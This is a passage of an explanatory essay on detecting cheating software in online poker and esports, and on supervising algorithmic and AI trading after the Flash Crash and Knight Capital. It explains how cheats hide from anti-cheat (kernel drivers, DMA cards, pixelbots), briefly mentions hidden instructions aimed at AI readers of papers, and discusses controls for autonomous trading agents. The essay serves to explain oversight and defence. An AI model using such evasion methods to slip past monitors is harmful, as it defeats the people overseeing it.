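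The closest poker equivalent of Regan's chess test is to measure how far an account's play departs from a computed strategy. Programs called solvers approximate what players call game theory optimal play, which in a two-player game is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. This strategy often mixes actions, such as betting a given hand 70% of the time and checking (declining to bet) the rest, so a single decision rarely proves much.

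Over many decisions, though, comparing a player's choices with the solver's is far quicker than looking at winnings. Suppose a strong player picks the solver's preferred action in 80% of difficult spots, and a player with RTA picks it in 90%. Over 400 such decisions, the expected counts are 320 and 360, and the strong player's standard deviation is √(400 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 8. The assisted player's expected count is therefore five standard deviations above the strong player's. If one hand in ten contains a difficult spot, collecting 400 of these decisions takes about 4,000 hands.

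Serious players study with solvers, so their unaided play can resemble assisted play. Someone who has learned to agree with the solver 88% of the time unaided is only about 1.2 standard deviations below the assisted player. When GGPoker announced a campaign against RTA in 2020, Barry Carter of PokerStrategy.com warned that some players at the highest stakes must play closely enough to computed strategy to trigger a less sophisticated detection system (Casino News Blogger, 2020). Students of the same solver also play alike, which makes comparisons between accounts less reliable. Similar play is stronger evidence when the accounts also share a device.

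Poker has no public rating for estimating how closely each player's decisions should match the software's, and sites keep their thresholds secret. GGPoker said it would rely on much more data analysis and on reports from players. It has since worked with GTO Wizard, which sells strategy software, and the two closed 31 accounts for breaking fair play rules, according to *Fedor Holz Says WSOP Bans Are Coming for Online Poker Cheaters*. Holz, GGPoker's integrity ambassador, said that users of real-time assistance (RTA) would also lose access to the World Series of Poker, which GGPoker had bought in 2024. The company had not officially confirmed the ban.

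### The Siberian bot business

*The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024) traces the largest known bot operation to a group of mathematically gifted students in Siberia. They had earned money playing online during the poker boom of the 2000s, then wrote software to play for them. In the early 2010s, their program beat entries from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Alberta in a computer poker contest, years before Libratus.

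The students first ran the bot with a few friends and then franchised it, under a name that players rendered as Bot Farm Corporation. According to Card Player's *New Report Details Major Siberian Poker Bot Operation*, partners rented offices, hired staff to run the software and shared their winnings. They also needed hundreds of real people to open "clean" accounts and show identity documents where a site asked for them. Leaked documents suggested that selling access brought in $10 million a year at one point. By 2015 sites were using software to weed out bots, and the group hired programmers to make its bots look more human.

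As those recruits show, an identity check can confirm that a real person opened an account but not who plays on it, which is what the rule concerns. The check still makes each extra account harder to get, because the operator has to find a willing person instead of inventing one. Regulators continue to rely on it. O'Toole (2026), executive director of Pennsylvania's Gaming Control Board, wrote to the state's online gambling operators that any who wanted an alternative to government photo ID for existing players had until 31 July to propose one.

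The group later sold its bot to anyone who would pay, and set up a company called Deeplay to supply bots to poker sites. Its founders told Chellel they wanted to become part of the solution, for instance by matching newcomers with opponents of similar skill. One of them defended the business by saying "we're in a capitalism game".

### Bans, refunds and disputes

Operators publish figures for the accounts they catch. Payment Expert's *Firm but fair partypoker terminates 277 bot accounts* (2019) reports that partypoker had closed 277 bot accounts and returned $735,000 to players by April 2019. Former professionals had trained its fraud team to recognise suspicious play. In a press release, 888poker (2024) reported blocking 161 accounts for using bots or real-time assistance in 2023 and refunding $362,893 to 4,068 players. European Business Magazine describes an unnamed operator that banned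 98 accounts in January 2026 and redistributed $156,446, within hours of a player exposing a bot farm on social media.

These refunds average about $1,600 to $2,700 per closed account, and 888poker's average $89 per victim. Such small sums are consistent with the arithmetic above, in which many accounts each win a little. These figures don't show what share of bots the operators catch. An operator that closes more accounts than last year may have improved its detection or may have more bots.

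Players who investigate suspected bots themselves often disagree with the operator. After an outside report accused 368 players of botting on Americas Cardroom, its chief executive, Phil Nagy, replied that the security team had already reviewed all of them and cleared more than half, according to the poker app Pokerrrr. Nobody outside the company has the evidence to tell whether most of the suspects were innocent or the reviewers missed some bots.

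In June 2025, a forum user called bob19123 went public after spending four months reporting more than 130 suspected bots to WPT Global. According to Brzozowski's *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy* (2025), the site banned many of the accounts and confiscated their funds. It paid him a reward of about $3.85 per bot, roughly $500 in total, but did not refund his losses. A representative said that refunds usually take more than three months. The user also alleged that the tracking program Hand2Note had worked with Deeplay to collect data and run bots.

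Americas Cardroom has at times been more open. In April 2019, after a vote, it adopted a policy of reimbursing victims of bots. ACR Rep (2019), in *Important annoucnement from WPN*, said it had also published the names of eight disabled accounts and the amount each affected player received. Players could at least use that list to check the decision against their own records.

### A referee who earns from every pot

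A poker operator earns rake, its cut of the pot, whether people or bots are betting, and it also investigates the bots, decides the cases and holds the money. Chellel said in *Poker bots have invaded online gambling* (Ryssdal, Hasan and McHenry, 2024) that sites lack a commercial incentive to exclude every bot, "because they all make money". He estimated the industry's revenue at about $3 billion a year, on bets of perhaps $100 billion or more.

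He also found that some operators wanted bots, particularly poker clubs, which are private groups that run their own games. Customers who find empty tables tend to leave, so "liquidity bots" fill the seats during quiet hours. Neither interview names the clubs or gives their share of the market, so it is unclear how common this is.

iPoker rejected the charge that it tolerates bots for the rake, saying that it closes an offending account however much the account has paid. Operators also have a good commercial reason to keep bots out. In a passage that Newser's *Bots Threaten the Future of Online Poker* (2024) quotes, Chellel explains that hobbyists' losses pay for both the professionals' profits and the rake, and hobbyists are leaving because they are tired of losing. Chris Moneymaker, the accountant whose victory in the 2003 World Series of Poker set off the online boom, told him that the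 game might not exist in a few years unless sites got control of bots.

Both accounts of the incentives can be true. A bot pays rake right away, while a discouraged hobbyist leaves months later and may blame her own play. If she gives up online poker, other sites also lose a possible customer, so the operator that let the bot in bears only part of the cost.

The same dependence on hobbyists gives operators a reason to be too strict with strong human players, who also take hobbyists' money. Some players have accused GGPoker of banning people for winning. A lawyer writing in Card Player said that whether a site may do that "depends on the jurisdiction." A professional with an unusually good record might therefore suspect the operator's motives when it bans her for RTA, and she cannot inspect the evidence.

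In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *RTS 16* requires operators to warn customers that they may be playing against bots or software-assisted people, and to explain how to report them. Operators must say which types of third-party software they allow, and must take measures to deter, prevent and detect any they prohibit. An operator may run its own bots, including liquidity bots, only if it clearly tells its customers.

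RTS 11 also requires operators to keep records for investigations, monitor how well their procedures work and explain how to complain about cheating. Neither standard sets a threshold of proof like FIDE's or provides for an outside body to rehear a disputed ban. Independent test houses check gambling products against the technical standards, according to the Gambling Commission's reply to a request for GGPoker's integrity report, but an operator whose product passes can still ban the wrong person.

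### Shutting out other software

For years, many sites let players run some software alongside the game. Trackers record past hands, and heads-up displays (HUDs) show opponents' statistics on the table. Operators had to decide which programs helped too much. Card Player reported that CoinPoker permanently banned accounts for "seat scripting", in which software picks seats to target weaker players. A seat script breaks neither of poker's old assumptions, since a person still plays every hand alone. But it removes the tedium of hunting for weak opponents, and that tedium used to give hobbyists some protection.

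A malware attack led GGPoker to stop drawing such distinctions. *Online Poker Cheating Scandal May Have Cost Players Up to $4M* (Conneller, 2026) reports that an attacker compromised Jurojin and IntuitiveTables, two programs for people who play many tables at once. The tampered versions installed a remote-access tool that exposed victims' hole cards. The enforcers who police bots also had to handle this attack, though it involved no bot. *Superuser Scandal* (Richards, 2026) reports that players had warned two sites about a suspicious account, and that one of them banned it, confiscated $100,000 and refunded the victims. Americas Cardroom reviewed two million hands, found no evidence of cheating and refused refunds. Some players dispute its conclusion.

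On 15 October 2026, GGPoker banned all third-party poker software and automation tools. *GGPoker Bans All Third-Party Poker Software After Security Incident* (Walsh, 2026) lists ten examples, including HUDs and the general automation program AutoHotkey. Automated warnings were due to start on 1 December. *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives* (Miller, 2026) reports that developers must remove all compatibility with GGPoker to get off its warning list, and that ordinary tools for arranging windows are still allowed. A complete ban is easier to apply than judging each program, but it also takes record-keeping tools away from players who used them honestly.

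GGPoker also added a check that compares each decision with the cards the opponent actually held, and looks for players who are right more often than honest play could explain. The company said the check had identified past cases. The check is suited to catching cheaters who can see opponents' hole cards. A bot that plays well without seeing those cards should look normal on this test.

Operators are also hiding the table from other programs. GGPoker's optional Screen Guard keeps hole cards out of screenshots and screen-sharing apps. Americas Cardroom turned on a similar feature, ScreenShield, by default from 4 November 2026, though players can turn it off. ScreenShield began as a defence against remote spying, but it can also hinder a bot or an RTA program that reads the cards from the screen. The warning system goes further, because GGPoker's software has to detect what else is running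 on a customer's computer.

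## Esports: inspecting the player's own computer

GGPoker's check on what else is running on a customer's computer is mild compared with those in competitive video games, whose publishers have inspected players' machines for years. In a first-person shooter such as Valorant or Counter-Strike 2, a player sees through a character's eyes and must aim at opponents before they aim at her. The game is designed for players who move the mouse by hand, with human reaction times and small errors. An aimbot is software that aims for the player, and a wallhack shows opponents through walls. In League of Legends, where two teams of five cast spells at each other, cheaters mostly use scripts that time the spells and dodge perfectly.

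The publisher's server runs the match and can refuse impossible requests, such as infinite ammunition, but it can't distinguish mouse movements made by a hand from those made by a program. In a fast shooter, it also has to send each player's computer the positions of some opponents who are still hidden, because they may step round a corner at any moment. The evidence of cheating is therefore on the suspect's own computer, which the suspect can alter, along with any program the publisher installs there to detect cheating.

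### Into the kernel

Early cheats altered the game program while it ran, or read opponents' positions from its memory. Publishers learned to detect them by looking for unfamiliar code in the game. Cheat developers then wrote cheats that run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every other program's access to memory. A cheat with kernel privileges can hide itself by falsifying what an ordinary anti-cheat program reads.

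Publishers responded with kernel-level anti-cheat, which runs with the same privileges as the cheats. Riot Games, the publisher of Valorant and League of Legends, launched its version, Vanguard, with Valorant in 2020. Koskinas's *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space* explains that Riot made part of Vanguard load at startup because a cheat that loaded first could install itself and remove its traces before the game opened.

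League had no such protection until 2024. In an article about the change, Koskinas reported that more than 10% of ranked games in the top tiers had a cheater. Up to 1 in 15 games worldwide had a scripter or a bot, and in some regions 1 in 5. Well-run scripts won about 80% of their ranked games. Bots played new accounts up to the required level, so a banned player could buy one for about $2. Riot once let banned players return if they wrote an apology, but had to ban 91% of them again within six months.

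By June 2026, Koskinas put the share at about 0.7% of ranked PC matches across both games. Most of the drop is probably real, but the figures aren't quite comparable. The older ones cover only League, and the newer one seems to count only cheaters Riot has caught. If each affected match has one cheater among its ten players, cheaters fill about 1 in 1,400 player slots.

Koskinas also reports that there are more distinct cheats than ever, many with only one user, because people now get AI coding agents to write them. A list of known cheats is little use against these, so Riot concentrates on detecting the ways cheats get into the kernel, which change less often than the cheats do.

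### Cards that read memory

Some cheaters then moved the cheat to a second computer. They plug a card into the gaming computer that copies the game's memory to the second one, where a program picks out the opponents' positions. The card uses direct memory access (DMA), an old feature that lets devices such as sound cards reach memory without going through the processor.

An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) protects modern computers by limiting which parts of memory each device can reach. In late 2025 Mohamed, also of Riot, described a flaw in some motherboards. Their firmware (the built-in software that starts the machine) reported that the IOMMU protection was on when it had not properly started it. A card could then insert code before Windows or Vanguard had loaded.

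Asus, Gigabyte, MSI and ASRock issued updates, and Riot said it would stop some players from launching Valorant until they had installed them. Mohamed wrote that Riot does not necessarily suspect these players of cheating, and that their computers' settings may only resemble those of cheaters. Riot was also considering whether to require the updates for everyone in Valorant's highest ranks.

In May 2026 an X user wrote that a Vanguard update had blocked most DMA cards that pose as storage drives. According to PC Gamer's *Riot taunts would-be hackers using physical hardware to cheat* (2026), the post said the cards then stopped working even with the game closed, and that only reinstalling Windows would fix them. Riot replied by congratulating the owners of "a brand new $6k paperweight", and some people concluded that Riot was destroying hardware.

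Riot later said that Vanguard does not damage hardware (Boukneter, 2026, *Riot responds to cheating claims about Vanguard blocking DMA devices*). Vanguard turns on IOMMU protection for accounts that Riot has identified as using DMA cards, and a card that keeps trying to read protected memory may then cause faults. An owner who switches the protection off may be able to use the card again elsewhere, but not in Riot's games.

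Riot's explanation fits the evidence better, since even Riot's accusers described ways to get the cards working again. But both accounts imply that the effect can last after the game closes. A player could fairly object that a penalty for cheating in one game then affects her other uses of the computer.

The next change, on 24 June 2026, eased the burden on honest players by letting them choose to run Vanguard only while a Riot game is open, provided that their computer passes a set of security checks. On such a computer, Windows uses a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) to record every driver that has loaded. Software can add to that record but not rewrite it, so Vanguard can check it afterwards instead of running from startup. Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard adds an on-demand mode that stops anti-cheat loading at boot* (2026) reports that 34.33% of machines are fully secured,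 a share that is rising by one to two percentage points a month. Only about 3% of weekly players lack the necessary hardware.

Koskinas describes these checks as the start of a "proof-of-life" layer for gaming. They can show that nobody has tampered with the computer, but not that a person is playing on it.

### Software that only looks at the screen

A visual aimbot works from the picture on the screen, so it doesn't need access to the game's memory. An object-detection model, AI trained to locate things in images, finds opponents, and another program moves the mouse towards them. Both can run on a second computer that receives the picture through a video cable. Koskinas calls these programs pixelbots and says they are Riot's next priority. Coding agents produce so many simple pixelbots for Valorant that he left those out of his chart of monthly bans.

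That leaves the player's aim as evidence, much as chess officials have only the moves. In 2024, mirageofpenguins wrote that the best models identified only 30 to 50% of aimbots from the input that reached the server.

Zhang, Sun and Qian (2026) tried to improve on this in *XGuardian* by using replays, the recordings that a game makes of each match. Their system takes a clip of about a second and a half around each kill and measures the speed, acceleration and changes of direction of the player's aim. A neural network scores the clips, and a second model combines the scores into a verdict on the player. An aimbot can produce jerks that no human hand makes. A wallhack may show up as too little movement, because a player who knows where an opponent will appear can aim there and wait.

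Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 5,486 Counter-Strike 2 players from the gaming platform 5EPlay, whose staff had labelled each one as a cheater or honest. The best of six runs had a false-positive rate of 4.1% and 90.7% "recall", which normally means the share of cheaters caught. But the paper weighted both figures by the size of each group, so its recall is the share of all players judged correctly, and about 94% of the players were honest. That run covered 1,819 players, including 108 cheaters, and the system misjudged about 169 players. If it caught nine cheaters in ten, it must have wrongly flagged about 158 honest players, or 9% of them. With one cheater in 1,400 seats, that error rate would give roughly 140 false positives for every cheater caught.

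Zhang and colleagues want human reviewers to decide whether to ban a player, using the system to find suspicious moments. They acknowledge that the system can't judge a player who gets no kills, and that it misses cheating that doesn't affect aim, such as passing secret information to teammates.

### Decoys for the aimbot

Two other teams give the software something false to aim at. Object detectors respond to patterns that mean nothing to people, so a designer can compute a texture that a detector classifies as a player but a person sees as a slightly odd patch of wall. Someone whose aim keeps locking onto that texture is probably using an aimbot. Hidden instructions in academic papers, which only an AI reader would follow, work on the same principle.

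Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player*, put 16 decoys on the walls of a Counter-Strike 2 map they had built. In simulated views, the decoys attracted an aimbot 96.9% of the time. They also made camouflage textures that hid players' characters from the aimbot 85.1% of the time. Twenty people then each played one match honestly and one with the aimbot. Whenever a player's aim passed over a decoy, a classifier judged whether its path looked abnormal, and three abnormal passes flagged the player. The system judged all 40 matches correctly. XGuardian identified only three of the 20 cheating matches, partly because it failed to process some of them.

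Wang and colleagues calculated, rather than observed, a false-positive rate of 3.49 × 10⁻⁸, or one honest player in about 29 million. The classifier misjudged 1 of the 306 passes in honest matches, and they used (1/306)³, the chance that it misjudges three particular passes. But honest players averaged about 15 passes per match, and misjudging any three would produce a false positive. There are 455 ways to choose three passes from 15, so the chance is closer to 1 in 65,000.

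Even that estimate may be too low. In a separate test on recorded aiming paths, the classifier mistook 2.64% of the honest ones for cheating, which would raise the chance of wrongly flagging an honest player to about 1 in 150 per match. If one seat in 1,400 holds a cheater and every cheater is caught, the lower error rate gives more than 40 correct flags for each wrong one, while the higher rate gives about nine wrong flags for each correct one.

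Requiring five abnormal passes would still catch every cheating player in the trial, and even at the higher error rate, it would flag only about 1 honest player in 32,000. These calculations assume that a player's passes are independent, which may not be true for someone who habitually stares at walls.

Decoys also work best when the designer knows which detector the aimbot uses. Wang and colleagues' decoys succeeded 100% of the time against the model they were designed for, but 58.8% of the time against the largest version they tried.

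Shaikh, Ni and Dacier (2026), in *Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs*, found that decoys placed on objects in the game were unreliable because lighting and perspective distorted their patterns. They instead drew decoys directly on the screen for a tenth of a second at a time. When they knew the aimbot's model, all but the smallest decoys scored above 90% on a measure that accounts for both missed and false detections. Against two newer models, the largest decoys still scored about 90%, while the smallest scored 21% and 46%.

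These scores show how reliably the software detected a patch, not how many cheaters a server would catch. The server gets evidence only if the player's character fires at the patch, and some aimbots aim but leave the firing to the player. For those, Shaikh and colleagues suggest flooding the screen with patches until the aimbot is useless. They say this would not spoil the game for honest players, which seems optimistic, though they concede that people may notice the larger patches. They did not measure how often honest players would shoot at a patch by accident.

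### What honest players give up

Kernel-level anti-cheat requires every player to trust a game company with the deepest level of access to their computer, although very few players cheat. Riot responds that an ordinary game program could already collect personal data, and that most of Vanguard's checks return only a yes or no. Vanguard does log the location of every code library loaded into League, which can include the player's user name, and Riot says it keeps such data in readily accessible storage for 14 days. Riot won't publish a full list of what Vanguard examines because cheaters would use it, so players can't check these assurances.

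Security is a separate concern, because even an honest company can write faulty software. Zhang and colleagues point to known vulnerabilities in commercial anti-cheat products. A flaw in a program with kernel privileges can give an attacker far more control than a flaw in an ordinary game. Running Vanguard only during play shortens the exposure but doesn't remove it.

Riot's anti-cheat software, Vanguard, shut out League of Legends' Linux users, about 800 a day, because Riot could not verify that their systems were intact. Vanguard also requires a working TPM on Windows 11. PC Gamer's *We have not confirmed any instance of Vanguard bricking anyone's hardware* describes a player who said the only options were to go back to Windows 10 or buy a new PC. Riot did not relax the requirement. Other players lost smaller things, such as their keyboard lighting, when Vanguard blocked a legitimate driver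 that cheaters had exploited. TweakTown's *Windows preview update KB51224010 is reportedly crashing Battlefield 6* (2026) describes a September 2026 update that reportedly crashed several games with built-in anti-cheat.

Hardware bans can also punish the wrong person, because they identify a machine rather than its user. Riot can ban a computer by the unique key in its TPM, which is often part of the processor, and a processor is much harder to replace than a $2 account. Litchfield (2026), in *Valorant player claims to have inherited hardware ban through secondhand CPU*, reports on a buyer who blamed a used processor's former owner for a ban. Riot's head of anti-cheat disputed parts of the story. He also said that hardware bans expire after four months, according to TweakTown's *Redditor buys a used Ryzen 7 5800X3D, gets locked out of Valorant* (2026).

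Assistive technology raises a harder problem. Someone who can't hold a mouse might play with software that turns head movements into mouse movements. Vanguard checks whether a program has submitted input to the game, and this software does. Riot could approve particular programs, but cheaters would then try to exploit them, which is why mirageofpenguins says tools that read the game's memory aren't approved. Software that steadies a trembling hand is even harder to judge because it is meant to improve the player's aim, so Riot would have to decide how much improvement is fair.

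### Tournaments on the organiser's machines

An organiser who holds a tournament in a hall can avoid much of this by supplying the computers. Players can't prepare those machines at home, and a referee can watch their hands and screens. Deep inspection also doesn't invade the players' privacy, because the organiser owns the machines. If players bring their own mice and keyboards, someone still has to check them, since a device can contain a small processor that generates input. But a second computer connected to the screen would be hard to hide.

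Like searches at chess tournaments, this makes cheating visible again, but only for as many players as the organiser can seat and supervise, and everyone else plays at home. If players earn their places in the hall through online qualifiers, a cheater can still take a place from an honest player, although she then has to compete for the prize without her software.

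## Stock exchanges: trading faster than anyone can supervise

Esports organisers can bring players into a hall and watch them, but stock exchanges have moved their trading out of halls. Software now trades openly, so exchanges don't have to detect it. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) wrote in a February briefing that professional trading without algorithms "can be considered an exception nowadays". The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) includes estimates that high-frequency trading firms, whose computers trade within thousandths or millionths of a second, accounted for roughly 55% of US share trading.

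Market rules relied on trading being slow enough for somebody to see a price, judge it, and stop if it looked wrong.

For each stock, an exchange keeps an order book, which lists the prices at which traders are willing to buy (bids) and sell (offers). Suppose the best bid is $40.00 for 200 shares, the next is $39.95 for 500, and the one after that is $30. An investor who sells 600 shares at whatever price she can get receives $40.00 a share for the first 200 and $39.95 for the rest. If she sells 1,000, the last 300 sell for $30 each, although nothing has happened to the company.

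To prevent such gaps, exchanges appoint market makers, firms that must quote both a bid and an offer throughout the day. They earn the difference between the two, called the spread. They must keep quoting even on a bad day, when they may not want to buy at any sensible price.

### A bid of one cent

For years, market makers met the wording of that obligation with stub quotes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) defined these as quotes so far from the market that nobody intends them to trade, such as a bid of a penny or an offer at $100,000. Stub quotes did little harm while people handled the orders, because a broker about to sell a client's $40 share for a cent would have phoned to check first.

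A computer with an order to sell at the best available price will sell for one cent if that is the best bid. The rule never required market makers to quote prices they were willing to trade at, because everyone expected a person to ignore unrealistic quotes.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, thousands of orders reached those quotes. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together and published their main findings on 30 September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

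At 2:32 p.m. New York time, when traders were already nervous about European government debt, an investment company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size, done partly by hand and partly with programs that also accounted for price and time, had taken more than five hours.

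A volume target makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, high-frequency firms bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Their trading counted as volume, so the program sold faster. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27, the price fell by more than 5%.

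At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover, even though the program kept selling until about 2:51. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is happening, so the pause probably helped by giving other firms' programs time to send buy orders. But we can't tell from a single crash how prices would have moved without the pause.

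Individual shares had no equivalent pause. The only circuit breaker (an automatic halt in trading) that covered them required a 10% fall in the whole market, which did not happen. Many market makers had their own safeguards, which stopped their systems when prices moved too sharply so that staff could check for bad data. Each firm was being careful, but when many of them withdrew at once, the stub quotes were the best prices left. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were at prices more than 60% away from their 2:40 level, including some at a penny or less and some at $100,000.

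After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade beyond that 60% line. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while one who had sold it for $17 did not. Nobody knew during trading where the line would be, so an investor who helped steady the price by buying at $15 could not tell whether she would keep her shares. The SEC later approved rules that made exchanges clarify in advance how and when they would cancel trades.

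### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Two years later, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012, its technicians installed new SMARS code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August, but they missed one of the eight servers. That server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

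Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and never retested the old function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg kept sending child orders even after the parent orders were complete.

The 212 parent orders produced about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million getting out of those positions.

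Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had acted on the e-mails when the market opened at 9:30, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, the surplus shares piled up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Nothing connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on Knight's monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the surplus shares had come from.

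Knight had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair SMARS while it traded. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

Knight's arrangements would have been adequate for a human trader who had gone wrong. A colleague could have read the e-mails, looked at the screen, asked the trader what she was doing and told her to stop before she had made a few dozen trades, whereas SMARS made about 90,000 trades in a minute.

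The US market access rule already required brokers to have automatic controls against this. The SEC had adopted it in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data, and it had fixed only that problem. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

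### Replacing the person who would have stopped

Regulators have since required automatic substitutes for the things a careful trader or supervisor used to do.

Price bands and trading pauses substitute for a human trader who would notice that a price looks wrong. After the Flash Crash, the SEC approved a trial in which trading in a large company's shares would pause if the price moved more than 10% in five minutes. It also banned stub quotes by requiring market makers to quote close to the best price in the market. For shares in the trial, a new quote had to be within 8% of the best price, and the firm had to replace it if the gap reached 9.5%. If the best bid was $40, for example, a market maker had to bid at least $36.80. The limits were looser near the open and close (20%) and for shares outside the trial (30%). From 2013, limit-up/limit-down replaced the simple pauses. It prevents trades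 outside a band that moves with the recent price, and pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band.

A band of this kind would not have saved Knight. Its orders helped move the price by more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 shares it traded, and those moves took place over 45 minutes. Most of its losing trades were at prices that looked reasonable individually.

Pre-trade limits are meant for that case. They replace the broker who reads an order before passing it on. The ESMA briefing, which followed a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries and a 2024 joint review by EU supervisors, distinguishes two kinds. A soft block warns the trader, who can override it, preferably only after retyping the details. A hard block rejects the order, and the trader can't get around it by changing the limit herself or splitting the order into smaller pieces. Any change to a hard limit should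 involve the firm's risk and compliance staff.

Firms must set hard limits on an order's price, value and volume, on the number of messages they send, and on how often a strategy can repeat itself without a person stepping in. ESMA adds that, besides checking each child order, a firm should compare their running total with the size of the parent order, to catch a program stuck in a loop. Knight made no such comparison between the orders entering SMARS and those leaving it.

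The kill switch, which cancels a program's orders and stops it trading, replaces the supervisor who walks over to a trader's desk, but a person may still have to decide to use it. EU rules require both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor it as it trades. ESMA does not accept the head of the trading desk as independent, and does not think an IT department has enough authority to challenge a trader. A firm that rents its algorithm must be able to switch it off without asking the supplier. These measures help with problems that develop over minutes, but at Knight's speed, a program would have made another 45,000 trades while a supervisor took 30 seconds to decide, so the automatic limits have to hold until she acts.

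Employers trust an experienced trader to behave tomorrow much as she did today. For algorithms, EU rules replace that trust with tests, which firms must run before they use an algorithm and again after any material change. ESMA regards it as good practice to consider a new test after retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Firms must also check that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. At Knight, a retest in 2005 could have revealed that Power Peg no longer stopped when it should.

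When an AI system places an order, investigators have to consult records instead of asking a trader why she did it. In *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) proposes minimum records for systems that keep learning. Firms would log each version of the model, when they retrained it, any change to the goal it optimises, and every human intervention. An investigator could then establish which model sent an order and what goal its designers had set, but might still be unable to say why it sent that order at that moment. The AFM concedes that such explanations are hard with complex models, which can also change their behaviour as the data change, even if nobody touches the code.

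### When AI does the trading

The ESMA briefing is not binding, but it interprets binding EU rules. One of its clarifications concerns approval clicks, like the one the resident with the garden plot made without reading the form. ESMA rejects some firms' argument that they do not trade algorithmically because a trader authorises each order. If a computer chose the price, quantity or timing, the rules on algorithmic trading apply even if a trader approved the order. This seems better than a rule that depends on how carefully the trader reviewed the order, which no supervisor could check.

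Neither set of EU trading rules mentions AI, and the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI trading as high-risk. ESMA instead applies the existing duties to it. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, so the firm has to be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. When the firm sets its limits, it should also take into account conventional trading programs that act on signals from generative AI.

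In April 2026, the AFM found that trading by fully autonomous AI agents was not yet widespread. Most AI in the markets worked within approvals and controls that people had designed, and agents could reach an exchange only through a broker or another firm with access. The AFM wants regulators to settle who is accountable before that changes. It proposes that every agent able to send, alter or cancel an order should have a "sponsor-of-record", a named person or company that supervisors can hold responsible for it. If an agent created other agents, they would inherit its regulatory status. The AFM worries, however, that agents might one day trade with each other outside authorised markets, where nobody checks for a sponsor.

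Sponsors and limits apply to one firm at a time. The AFM is also concerned that if many firms use similar models and data, their systems may all sell together. It recommends that firms test how their models behave when others react in the same way, and that supervisors examine interactions between models as well as single strategies. The withdrawal of market makers on 6 May 2010 is a good reason to do this, since each firm's safeguard would have passed a test of that firm alone.

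The AFM's own example is less clear. In April 2025, an X account with just over 1,100 followers falsely reported that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes, the S&P 500 went from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, then fell back when the White House denied the story. The AFM blames trading models that reacted together to the rumour. But human traders could read it too, and the AFM does not separate their buying from the software's.

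### First come, first served, in millionths of a second

The order book uses a version of the garden plots' booking rule. If two traders bid the same price, the one whose order arrived first trades first, and if two traders want the same offer, the first to reach it gets it. When the traders were people, this rewarded whoever committed to a price early, and small differences in arrival time were mostly luck.

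Suppose a market maker is offering a share at £10.01 when news raises its value to £10.05. Anyone who buys before she withdraws the offer gains 4p at her expense. She sends a cancellation, and five other firms send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so if all six firms are equally fast, her cancellation arrives first only one time in six. Buying faster computers doesn't help her if the other five buy them too. She can protect herself by quoting a wider spread, which ordinary investors then pay.

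*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) compares the E-Mini, a future on the S&P 500 that trades in Chicago, with a New York fund that follows the same index. Over an hour, the two prices move together almost perfectly, but over a millisecond they are hardly related. When one moves, the other is briefly out of date, and a fast trader can profit from the difference. Between 2005 and 2011, competition cut the typical duration of these opportunities from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the typical profit on each barely changed. The paper estimates that they were worth about $75 million a year for this pair.

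Ordinary market data don't show who lost a race, because orders that arrive too late never trade. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) uses the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The sample covers 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to the NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

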